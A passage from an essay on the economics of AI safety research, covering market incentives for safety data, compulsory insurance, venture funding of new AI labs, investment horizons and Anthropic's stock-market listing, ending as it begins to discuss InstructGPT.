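where λ is the price of an example and A measures how strongly the firm's profit depends on its unit cost. Take the same b and β, and suppose that a rise of 0.01 in unit cost would reduce profit by $200,000, which makes A $20 million. If each example costs $1, the firm stops at 10,000. If the provider has already supplied the equivalent of 4,000, the firm buys only 6,000. The provider's work then saves the firm money without making the chatbot any safer. It improves safety only once it exceeds what the firm would have bought anyway.

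Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise industry profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. The firm gains from this switch, but the industry as a whole does not. The size of the effect depends on the number of firms and on γ, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for another's. With three firms, γ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, Tsoy's formulas give a level of safety data about 76% above the level that maximises industry profit.

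More competition does not always improve safety, though. As the number of firms grows, each sells less and has less to gain from preventing accidents, so each wants less safety data.

The provider may invest too little for a different reason. Its safety data helps every firm, but each firm bargains separately and pays for only part of the benefit it receives. Suppose the firms pay a flat subscription, the provider gets half of the gains from each bargain, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the firms still add data of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize industry profit. The firms would collectively be willing to pay the provider to collect more, but they can't arrange this by bargaining separately.

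In that example the chatbots are just as safe as they would otherwise be, but the industry wastes money because each firm buys data that the provider could have collected once for all of them. Safety suffers when the best level of provider data is higher than the firms would ever reach by themselves. Competition between providers need not solve the problem, since Tsoy finds that it lowers fees but leaves investment in safety unchanged when switching providers is costly.

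Tsoy also considers minimum safety rules. A rule for the firms changes nothing if they already meet it, but a stricter one raises the total amount of safety data and never reduces the provider's contribution. A minimum for the provider can't lower the total either, and a moderate one raises industry profit while the firms are still adding data, because it reduces duplication. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, a weak rule could make AI less safe. Tsoy doesn't find this effect, but a very strict rule could lead firms to give up the AI model or drive the provider out of the market. Fines for accidents increase investment and reduce profits, while subsidies increase both but need public money.

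These results assume that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly and that no firm can use AI to drive its rivals out of business. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and deals only with smaller errors that become rarer as training data grows. This describes refinement training well, but not exploratory research, where years of work may produce nothing and a single result may change what is possible. The model therefore supports the claim that markets pay for ordinary reliability, but it can't show whether they pay for harder safety research.

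### Insurance and public grants

Trout proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy for the harder risks. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research. Insurance can make a company less careful, since the insurer will pay for its accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to counter this, for instance by inspecting its customers, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Insurers sometimes pay for safety research too, as American car insurers do by jointly funding an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

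Trout sees little need for compulsory insurance against small accidents that affect customers, because buyers and lawsuits already give companies a reason to prevent them. A law requiring many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm would do little good, because insurers would exclude the worst disasters and the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

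Trout thinks a better law would apply only to the few companies at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks. Each company would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover from an independent insurer. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide much more than $500 million, so the government would encourage the labs to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the labs didn't, the government could compel insurance companies to cover the risk together.

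A single insurer for all the leading labs would have a better reason to pay for safety research than any one lab does. If one lab adopted a method that another had developed, the insurer would save money on both, so it would not lose the benefits that spill over from one lab to another. The insurer would also not care which lab won the race.

The precedent is American nuclear power, where plant operators responded to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island by setting up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Its findings now affect the premiums they pay their mutual insurer. However, the plants' liability insurance was in place before the accident and did not prevent it. Trout accepts that sceptics have a point, but sees the history as a reason to prefer a mutual to an ordinary insurance company.

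Insurers would also struggle to price a risk that has caused almost no past losses. Trout replies that they can still require specific precautions and charge companies more if they operate on a larger scale. Trout also prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence rules, a company usually pays only if it was less careful than is normal in its industry, so a monopoly insurer could save money by keeping normal standards low.

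Even a well-designed insurance scheme would leave part of the exploratory research unfunded. Insurers would have reason to study how to control untrustworthy AI agents or test for dangerous capabilities, because the results would apply to systems their customers already have. Trout doesn't expect them to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on those systems. Public grants are the usual way to fund such work, because a government can pay for a result without needing to own it. Premiums would also reflect only smaller disasters, since nobody could collect on a policy after a permanent loss of human control.

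### How outside costs return to the firm

Defenders of the market reply that companies already bear some of the costs they seem to escape. A lab that harms outsiders may lose its reputation, face lawsuits and find it harder to hire.

Concern for reputation encourages caution most when the public can tell which company was at fault. Trout expects a serious AI accident to damage the whole industry, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power. Careful labs would then suffer for a careless lab's mistake, so each would have less reason to be careful. The same threat gives labs a shared reason to police one another, but nuclear operators began to do this effectively only after Three Mile Island.

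Victims can sue under existing law. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether this is enough, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and the developer, the company that built the application and the user may share responsibility. Tsoy adds that moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider doesn't affect safety, because the provider raises its fees to match. Additional liability increases investment in safety if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost may leave companies with less reason to invest.

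A company also can't pay out more than it owns. Trout judged that the big technology companies could survive a $20 billion claim but that many AI start-ups might not. Anthropic has since raised about four times that sum in its stock market listing, so the problem now applies more to smaller labs and to much larger disasters.

Competition for staff could matter more for exploratory research, because some researchers care about safety whether or not customers do. A lab that ignores safety may have to pay them more or lose them to a rival. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives a reason to doubt this pressure: workers who think AI development is dangerous can tell themselves that someone else will do the job if they quit. But by the essay's own reasoning, the effect of quitting depends on how much better a worker is than their replacement, so exceptional researchers have real influence. A reader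 of the essay also asked why chief executives, who have far more control than employees, would keep funding more capable systems if they feared for their own lives. Some researchers also want to publish their work. A lab that lets them gives its results to competitors, but it may accept that in order to hire them.

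## The view that investors will pay for fundamentally new AI

Most of the safety work described so far improves systems that customers already use. Venture funds rely on a few very large successes, so they can back projects that have no customers yet. Some people therefore expect investors to pay for fundamentally new AI. They think even a small chance of building the system that replaces today's language models is worth a great deal.

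### A portfolio of long shots

Suppose a fund makes 20 investments of $50 million each, or $1 billion in total. Each has a 5% chance of returning $3 billion and otherwise returns nothing. Each investment therefore returns $150 million on average, and the 20 together return an average of $3 billion, three times what the fund spent. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the fund has about a 64% chance of at least tripling its money.

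The calculation assumes that the failure of one project makes the others no more likely to fail. It also depends heavily on the 5%.

| Assumption about the 20 investments | Average return | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each has a separate 5% chance | $3 billion | 64% |
| There is a 50% chance that no new approach can succeed; otherwise each has a separate 10% chance | $3 billion | 44% |
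| All succeed together or fail together, with a 5% chance of success | $3 billion | 5% |
| Each has a separate 1% chance | $0.6 billion | 18% |

If all the projects succeed or fail together, the average return is still $3 billion, but the fund loses everything 19 times out of 20. The $3 billion average is also too high, because 20 companies with the same breakthrough would compete for the same customers. If only one of them could return $3 billion, the fund would get back $150 million on average. If the projects instead succeed or fail independently, and each has a 1% chance of success, the fund loses $400 million on average. It breaks even when each project's chance is 1 in 60, or about 1.7%, and nobody can estimate the prospects of an untested research idea that precisely.

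New AI labs share the risk that ordinary language models will keep improving quickly enough that customers don't need any of the proposed replacements. Drug projects also share risks. In *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, Lo and Siah (2021) simulated a fund that buys 23 early drug projects, partly with borrowed money. When they raised the correlation between the projects' results from 0 to 0.4 (1 means they always move together), the shareholders' chance of a loss rose from 10.9% to 24.4%. In *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, Conter and Ion (2025) report that drug developers increasingly pursue the same biological targets, which makes their successes and failures more correlated.

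The argument depends on venture returns being very uneven, and in the past they have been. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined American start-ups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but they produced about half of all the money returned. Investors could not reliably identify these start-ups in advance. At one successful firm, the scores that partners gave start-ups when they invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns.

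By that record, a 5% chance of a sixtyfold return is generous. A sixtyfold return also requires a low purchase price, since the company has to become 60 times as valuable as it was when the fund bought its shares, or more if it issues new ones. In January 2026, Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reported valuations of $1.5 billion for Flapping Airplanes and $32 billion for Safe Superintelligence, both new labs. For a sixtyfold return, Flapping Airplanes would have to reach $90 billion and Safe Superintelligence $1.92 trillion, which is more than Anthropic was worth when it listed. *Do venture capitalists beat a random benchmark?* (Klement, 2026) describes research in which American venture funds did no better than a random choice of start-ups, and did worse than random where they paid the highest prices.

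### Testing an idea before paying for all of it

Investors can improve their odds by paying in stages. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its average value is $100, so it isn't worth funding. But suppose a test gives a good result 10% of the time, and a project with a good result has a 10% chance of working. The investor can then spend the $110 only after a good result, for an average gain of $890. Since a good result comes one time in ten, the test is worth running if it costs less than $89.

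An AI lab can run this kind of test by training a small model before paying for a large one, although the small model may not show how the large one will perform. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found that cheap tests had shifted venture funding towards ideas whose prospects investors could learn quickly, and away from complex technologies whose first experiments cost more and reveal less.

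The venture firm Leonis Capital argued in September 2026 that a breakthrough in a general-purpose AI model can reach paying customers within months, whereas most technology that depends on new science needs years of development and then factories or regulatory approval. But AI labs lack the clear milestones of biotechnology, where each stage of a clinical trial gives outsiders a reason to raise or lower their valuation of the company. A drug start-up can even sell a project that has only a 1 in 20 chance of success, because a large drug company can check the first results and patents protect the discovery.

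Staged funding also works badly if the first experiment is very expensive. In *Kingmaking*, Zava (2026) calculates that doubling the cost of a first training run removes about two thirds of the investors who could pay for it. If the remaining investors think alike, they will overlook the same ideas. Having already spent so much, they also gain less by stopping early, so Zava expects the companies they fund to fail later and on a larger scale.

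A research lab that survives its first test usually needs more money for the next one. Kerr and colleagues suggest that the most experimental projects may need a boom to start, because investors are then more confident that somebody will fund the later rounds. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies, found that investors who lose faith in one approach have usually moved their money to another approach within AI. Funding for computer vision fell by 67%, for example, but total private investment in AI never halved for long. Investors still have a reason for caution, because the study also found that companies met the deadline for only about 10% of 239 public promises that named a target year.

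### Why newcomers gain more from replacing a product

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from a language model. A new system would earn $12 billion a year but take all the old model's customers. The company would gain only $2 billion a year by launching it, while a newcomer would gain the full $12 billion. Economists call the existing company's weaker incentive the replacement effect. Kenneth Arrow described it in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), where he called a monopolist's existing position "a strong disincentive to further innovation".

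The replacement effect gives newcomers a stronger incentive than incumbents for both incremental and fundamental research, but the proportional difference is smallest for the inventions that change the most. If a new system would earn $100 billion and replace a product that earns the incumbent $10 billion, the incumbent gains $90 billion and a newcomer gains $100 billion, so their incentives are nearly equal. For inventions that reduce production costs, Arrow shows that the ratio of the newcomer's incentive to the incumbent's is greatest when the improvement is very small. Arrow's mathematics therefore does not quite support the common use of the replacement effect to explain why large companies prefer incremental work.

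Kerr and colleagues explain the preference better. They argue that large organisations find it hard to end failing projects, partly because the managers have careers to protect, so they start less experimental ones. David Cahn of Sequoia Capital, which invested in Flapping Airplanes, likewise argues that corporate politics favours fashionable ideas over radical ones that may take years to prove.

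The best measurements of the replacement effect come from computer disk drives, which went through several generations as the disks became smaller. Only about half of the established manufacturers moved to a new generation, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers, according to Igami's 2013 working paper. The final version, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017), attributes at least 57% of the innovation gap between established companies and newcomers to the fear of replacing their own products. This fear held established companies back even though they could innovate more cheaply and had a strong reason to act before their rivals. However, everyone in the industry knew that smaller disks were coming and companies had to decide when to make them, whereas nobody knows which new kind of AI will work, if any.

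Arrow also assumes that the monopolist has no rivals who could invent. Suppose instead that a competitor will launch the $12 billion system if the incumbent does not. The incumbent will lose its $10 billion in either case, so it gains the full $12 billion by launching first. *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D* (Cozzi, 2007) argues more generally that a company has no reason to hold back its research if its product will become obsolete just as soon without that research.

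Incumbents can therefore fund new work as a hedge while still selling their current products, accepting a small cost now to limit a large loss later. Arrow thought that a large corporation with many small research projects could act as its own insurer. A corporation can also buy shares in somebody else's project. GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company, helped lead the first investments in Flapping Airplanes. GV's *Better Wings* describes this as a bet against the industry's focus on scale, an approach Google itself follows. Nvidia, which sells chips for training language models, invested in AMI Labs, a start-up that wants to replace those models with world models. The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* reported in March 2026 that Meta had not invested but expected to work with the start-up.

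### The limits of language models

Another argument for new research starts with the valuations of AI companies, which suggest that investors expect AI to do much of the work that companies now pay people to do. If language models can't do that work, the labs and their rivals must find a system that can, or shareholders will be disappointed.

Supporters of this argument point out that a language model needs far more examples than a person does to learn a skill. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and it loses anything outside the window that it has not stored elsewhere. It does not improve with practice, because its weights stay fixed. A new bookkeeper gradually learns which clients send invoices late and which make the same mistake every spring. After a year, that knowledge may be the main reason the bookkeeper is hard to replace.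 A language agent can keep notes on the same clients, but the notes may leave out a detail that later matters.

Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs after leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist. He argues that language models do not plan ahead and that digital data alone cannot teach them how the physical world works, according to DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn writes that the main obstacle to further progress is getting AI to learn from less data. Mint reports that many leading researchers think current models will never match human intelligence. The largest AI companies dispute this, and people on both sides have money at stake.

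Even if the weaknesses are real, investors may not need something new. Language models already earn large sums, and labs may be able to reduce the weaknesses through incremental work, such as longer context windows, better memory files and more frequent training. If investors do need a new kind of system, their need doesn't make any particular project more likely to succeed, and they may lose their money.

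The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that language models will not lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, he expects that a future approach will need very little further research to get from its first important use to superintelligence. If he is right, a successful lab could pull far ahead before its rivals copied the method. It would also have little time to find and correct the system's faults, which developers have been able to do with language models.

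Investors may still fund a fundamentally new AI system even though customers prefer products they can direct. Social media companies have made large profits from recommendation systems that outsiders can't inspect, despite the harm those systems do.

### Curiosity and prestige

Some researchers would work on new kinds of AI even if they expected to earn little from it. Arrow observed in 1962 that universities, governments and private individuals did most basic research, and that motives other than money mattered to both the researchers and their supporters. Scientists may want to be the first to solve a problem, or to impress other scientists.

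MuZero, a DeepMind system, learned to play Go, chess and video games without being given the rules. People who worry about new kinds of AI often cite it as evidence that researchers enjoy science and impressive demonstrations enough to build such systems without a profit motive. The example is imperfect because DeepMind belonged to Google, which could afford to wait for a return and also benefited from DeepMind's reputation. Curiosity matters most if the next kind of AI depends mainly on new ideas, since researchers will still need investors if it requires billions of dollars' worth of computing.

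Investors can also use these motives to recruit. Cahn describes Flapping Airplanes as offering the independence and long horizons of a PhD with pay closer to that of a large technology company. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said he had promising ideas he wanted to investigate, but did not promise that they would lead to a product. According to Leonis Capital, the price of a new lab depends partly on who founded it and who is willing to join, much as in an auction for talent. Investors may therefore fund an unusual idea because they want the person who has it.

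### A moving target

Sceptics accept that investors will fund some long shots, but doubt that many of the resulting systems will replace language models. A new system has to beat the models on sale when it is ready, and those will have improved since work on it began. Suppose a start-up needs two years to develop a method ten times as efficient as today's. If established labs triple their efficiency each year, their methods will be nine times as efficient as today's by then, and the start-up's advantage will have almost disappeared.

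Established labs also have feedback from customers and data from earlier products. Radical Ventures thinks new labs are limited less by money than by the difficulty of securing guaranteed access to computing for several years. It also warns that a struggling lab may lose its staff to incumbents that offer ten times the pay.

Incumbents can recover even after a newcomer reaches the market first. A new company, Prairietek, introduced a 2.5-inch disk drive in 1989 and initially dominated sales. By the end of 1990, its established competitor Conner Peripherals had 95% of the market, according to Shortform's *Case Studies in Innovation*. Conner was already selling its older drives to the laptop makers that wanted the smaller ones. OpenAI or Anthropic could similarly overtake a newcomer whose new kind of AI appeals to their current customers.

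Investors who back new labs often cite OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a small research team can catch up with much larger companies. Of the two, only OpenAI is a good precedent for funding a new approach, because it bet on large language models while they were unproven. Anthropic's founders were already convinced of that approach when they left OpenAI, and they succeeded by following it.

A new lab might not need to beat the incumbents if it can sell to them. Ámbito's *Neolabs* explains that a much cheaper way to train or run AI would be valuable to companies that already operate at large scale. But Arrow pointed out that ideas are hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge what an idea is worth without learning it, and then no longer needs to pay for it. Patents only partly solve this problem, and employees take what they know with them when they change companies.

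Incumbents may therefore prefer to buy the whole lab or hire its researchers. Radical Ventures ranks this outcome for new labs between joining the frontier and collapse, but says few suitable buyers are left. In some deals, the buyer hires the staff and investors get little or nothing. By Huxiu's count, other companies have absorbed 60% to 80% of the AI companies that failed over the past four decades.

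## Whether short investment horizons favour incremental research

An investor who likes an idea for a new kind of AI may still refuse to fund it if the return will come too late. A payment in eight years is worth less than the same sum today, because today's money can earn a return in the meantime. To compare projects that pay at different times, investors discount each expected payment by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly return they could get elsewhere and t is the number of years until the payment.

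Suppose project A costs $100 million and has a 90% chance of returning $130 million in one year. Project B costs the same and has a 10% chance of returning $2 billion in eight years. On average A returns $117 million and B returns $200 million, so an investor who didn't mind waiting would choose B. At a discount rate of 10%, A is worth $117 million divided by 1.1, or about $106 million today. B is worth $200 million divided by 1.1^8, or about $93 million, which is less than it costs. At a discount rate of 5%, B is worth more than A.

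| Discount rate | A, paying in one year | B, paying in eight years | B, if it paid in three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $111 million | $135 million | $173 million |
| 8% | $108 million | $108 million | $159 million |
| 10% | $106 million | $93 million | $150 million |
| 25% | $94 million | $34 million | $102 million |

Discounting makes slow projects less attractive to investors, so it favours improvements to existing AI over new kinds of AI only if the new kinds take longer to pay off, as the last column shows.

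Some investors use a discount rate as high as 25% because most start-ups fail. But B's value already accounts for its 90% chance of failure, so these investors count the same risk twice. This mistake lowers their estimate of B's value much more than A's because the higher rate compounds over eight years.

Investors can sometimes sell before the final payment. If early results raised B's chance of success to 30% after three years, B would then be worth about $373 million at a 10% discount rate, and the first investor could sell to a buyer who can judge the results. When outsiders can't tell promising research from wasted money, an investor who needs to sell soon is safer with a project that already has sales.

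### Slow research in other industries

Cancer drugs allow a fairly clean test of whether companies avoid slow research. Regulators usually want evidence that a drug makes patients live longer, which takes longer to show when patients survive for many years anyway. One trial of a drug for advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, while a trial in early prostate cancer took 18.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compared the number of trials for different types and stages of cancer with how long patients survived. Where the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 8.7% fewer trials. The pattern was stronger in trials funded by companies than in publicly funded ones. Companies did not neglect slow-moving blood cancers in the same way, because regulators accept blood counts as an early sign that a treatment works.

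*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* reports data that seem to contradict an earlier finding of this kind. Drug companies mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and patients with some of these survive for a long time. But these cancers are very common, so a successful drug would have many buyers. A count of trials that doesn't allow for the number of patients can't separate the effect of survival time from the effect of market size.

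Impatience only partly explains the cancer results. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the date of application, so an 18-year trial can use up most of the time in which a company could sell the drug without competition. AI labs depend much less on patents, and they can run a new model through standard tests within days. Those tests provide an early sign of success, as the blood counts do. The cancer comparison fits exploratory safety research better, since there is no agreed early sign that a method will control AI systems much more capable than today's.

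Scientists may also do different work when their funder is patient. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with almost 400 similarly accomplished scientists who relied mainly on government grants. The institute, a charity, backs a person for years at a time and tolerates early failure. The government grants were shorter, paid for projects described in advance and were hard to renew after a failure. The institute's scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers that ranked among the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops, as expected of people taking larger risks.

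The charity gave its scientists freedom and prestige as well as time, so the comparison can't show how much the longer horizon mattered. Its approach is a good precedent for donors who want to fund theoretical work or small experiments in AI, but a weaker one for training large models, where a researcher with ten years of salary but few computers could do little.

Companies sometimes give up long-term research even when they can afford it. *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) examined large American companies between 1980 and 2006 and found that the number of scientific papers per company fell by about 20% a decade. Investors came to value companies' scientific research less, but they valued patents as much as before. The paper links the change to foreign competition and to companies narrowing their range of businesses. Science remained useful for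 invention, but companies gained less from doing it themselves.

That decline may therefore be due more to spillovers than to short horizons. A company with few lines of business has fewer ways to use an unexpected discovery, and competitors may use it instead, as OpenAI did with Google's transformer. Frontier labs still employ many researchers because the labs can quickly put a better training method into a product. The number of papers these labs publish would be a poor measure of how much long-term research they do, since they keep many results private.

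The supply of money also affects how much risk investors take. *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed more than 12,000 American start-ups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2004. Start-ups funded when many others were raising money were less likely to go public. Those that did were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which later inventors cited more often.

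Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found evidence that having more money makes venture investors more adventurous. To test whether hot markets simply coincide with good ideas, they looked at periods when buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised unusually large sums. Pension funds and universities often invest in buyout and venture funds together, so venture funds can have more to spend at those times for reasons unrelated to the quality of start-ups.

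The present boom should help new kinds of AI for the same reason. However, nearly half of this year's venture investment in AI has gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so investors may not be any more willing to fund unusual ideas.

### The narrowing of AI research

Investors' impatience might lead AI researchers to crowd into fewer kinds of work. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos measured the range of topics in AI preprints. The range grew at first, as researchers tried deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) on new problems, then stopped growing and may have begun to shrink.

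Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities and public laboratories did, concentrating on language, computer vision and information retrieval. Elite American universities that often collaborated with companies also had a fairly narrow focus. Smaller universities may have helped preserve variety.

These results describe the field before ChatGPT, when companies' share of AI research was already growing quickly. According to *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. About 70% of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. More recently, neolabs have given researchers with unusual ideas another source of money. Neither trend shows whether AI research has continued to narrow, because the number of companies using an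 approach and the number of approaches can move in opposite directions.

Short horizons may not have caused the narrowing that Klinger and colleagues found. University researchers also move towards a method that works, and deep learning suited the chips they already had. And narrow research does not have to be incremental. The companies concentrated on language, and their work included the early GPT models, which were a gamble at the time and changed the field.

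### When AI investors expect to be paid

Some AI investors, unlike drug companies, don't expect to wait many years for a return. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that AI able to outthink leading human experts and operate laboratory equipment would "become widely available within a few years", according to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public*. A project that produced such a system would resemble the three-year version of B, which is worth more than A at any discount rate below about 31%, so even a quite impatient investor could want to fund it.

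Some analysts also forecast large gains soon. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Melius Research set a two-year target of $155 for Anthropic's shares, which went on sale at $83. Reaching that target would mean a return of about 37% a year. Morningstar was more cautious and estimated a share's value at $92. Neither price shows whether the analysts expect superhuman AI or just more sales of ordinary software.

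Expecting a breakthrough soon can make slower research less attractive. Suppose that every year there is a 10% chance that a competitor's AI makes a project worthless. At a 10% discount rate, this risk cuts the value of the eight-year version of B from $93 million to $40 million. The three-year version falls from $150 million to $110 million and remains worth funding. Investors who expect a decisive breakthrough soon therefore have a reason to fund whichever project could achieve it first.

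The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The first steps are incremental, since Anthropic's existing language models help to write the code and run the experiments for the next ones. The result might still be a very different kind of system. Short investment horizons therefore do not necessarily limit research to small changes, because many quick improvements could add up to a large change within a few years.

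### What a stock-market listing changes

Quarterly results can encourage a listed company's managers to cut research. *A double-edged sword*, a study of investment in young companies, summarises earlier work which found that managers reduce research spending to meet short-term profit targets, especially if analysts publish forecasts and the managers might lose their jobs for missing them. Frequent trading by institutional investors adds to the pressure.

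*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) found that listing on a stock exchange reduced the average number of citations to a company's later patents by about 40%. Because companies may choose to list just after their best discoveries, Bernstein compared companies that applied and listed with others that applied and then withdrew. Some withdrew because share prices fell after they applied, a reason largely unrelated to their research. Skilled inventors left the listed companies and those who stayed became less productive, though the companies also hired new inventors and bought inventions from outside.

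In *Financial Dependence and Innovation*, Acharya and Xu (2017) found evidence more favourable to stock market listing. In industries that rely heavily on outside money, listed companies produced more patents than similar private companies, and their patents were better and more novel. In industries that could pay for their own growth, listing brought no clear advantage. Frontier labs need unusually large amounts of outside money, so listing could let them take on research they would otherwise have to postpone. But patents are a poor measure of the labs' work, and few companies in either study resembled these labs.

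Anthropic is the first frontier lab to sell shares to the public. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. The shares opened at $111.50 and then fell to about $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* reports that OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027.

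The new shareholders cannot force Anthropic to put profit first. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that once most of the founders have gone and this share has disappeared, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing the board will be slow.

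The trust needs a committee's agreement to choose a majority of Anthropic's seven directors. It elects three by itself, and other shareholders, including the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must agree, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a duty to consider more than profit, which gives them more freedom than an ordinary board has. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have failed in their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other people's interests. Anthropic's directors can likewise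 approve research that makes money late or never makes any, but their duty does not require them to spend any particular amount on it.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic will accept delays. It disclosed that it had postponed training a powerful model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems were safe, and said Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. But thezvi reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as making a general slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. The political scientist Sarah Kreps expects the real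 test to come when the public benefit conflicts with profit, Boston 25 News reports.

A falling share price could still put pressure on managers who cannot lose a vote. Anthropic would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and its staff's shares would be worth less. Most people who held shares before the listing can't sell all of them for up to 180 days, and the founders and largest holders face limits for up to a year. The effect on recruitment and staff's patience may therefore take time to appear.

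### What a downturn would do

Some people argue that a fall in the stock market would push frontier labs from ambitious research towards products. The argument took shape in early 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at about $260 billion, more than four times as much as Anthropic. Since Anthropic's models were among the best at programming, the gap suggested that investors mainly hoped OpenAI, with its famous chatbot, would become the next Google, rather than that it would build AGI first. Such investors might tolerate losses during a boom but demand profits in a downturn. Labs would then move staff and computers to work such as automating customer service, slowing progress towards AGI.

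Later valuations support the idea that investors care about revenue. Anthropic concentrated on business customers, its sales grew quickly, and it was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price. At the time, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

However, labs now seem to face less of a trade-off between products and AGI research. In 2025 it was plausible that an AI able to do AI research would earn nothing until it led to AGI. Anthropic has since found a large market for its coding agent, and its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's own code, according to The Business Times. A lab that needed more revenue might spend more on coding agents, which could also speed up its research. It would be more likely to cut work with no obvious customer, including work on new kinds of AI and exploratory safety research.

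How sharply Anthropic would have to cut depends on its computing contracts. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease equipment and services at $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Those 12-month payments are slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. But many customers can stop paying at any time, and the five largest supply about a quarter of revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

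Anthropic has a large reserve against such a loss. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and has since raised about $105 billion by selling shares. Together these would cover more than three years of payments at the first year's rate, even without any revenue, but the payments will rise and Anthropic has other costs.

Computing contracts that can't be cancelled might protect research for a while. If customers left, Anthropic would still have to pay for the computers those customers had been using, so running experiments on the computers would cost little extra. A lab that could cancel its contracts would save money by giving up the computers. But once Anthropic's cash reserve ran low, it would need customers or new investors, whatever its founders wanted.

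In a downturn, neolabs with no revenue would run out of money sooner. *Financial Distancing* (Howell, Lerner, Nanda and Townsend, 2020) found that early-stage venture investment in the United States fell by 38% in the first two months of the covid-19 pandemic, while later-stage investment changed little. It also found that, over four decades, venture-backed companies' inventions during recessions received fewer citations, were less original and had weaker links to basic science. A downturn could therefore make AI research more incremental by closing companies that do less incremental work, even if no frontier lab changed its plans.

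Other funders could replace part of the lost money. Google can pay for research from its advertising business, though its shareholders are already uneasy about the cost, and the American and Chinese governments might each fund research to avoid falling behind the other. Some people who want AI development to slow down hope that a crash would give them time to negotiate limits between the two countries. But a crash could also leave less money for research on how to control existing systems.

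## Whether customers pay for alignment

A lab that can no longer count on investors has to support itself with revenue from customers. The best evidence that customers will pay for alignment dates from 2022, when OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions because OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token.

### The success of InstructGPT

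Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to GPT-3 in three steps:

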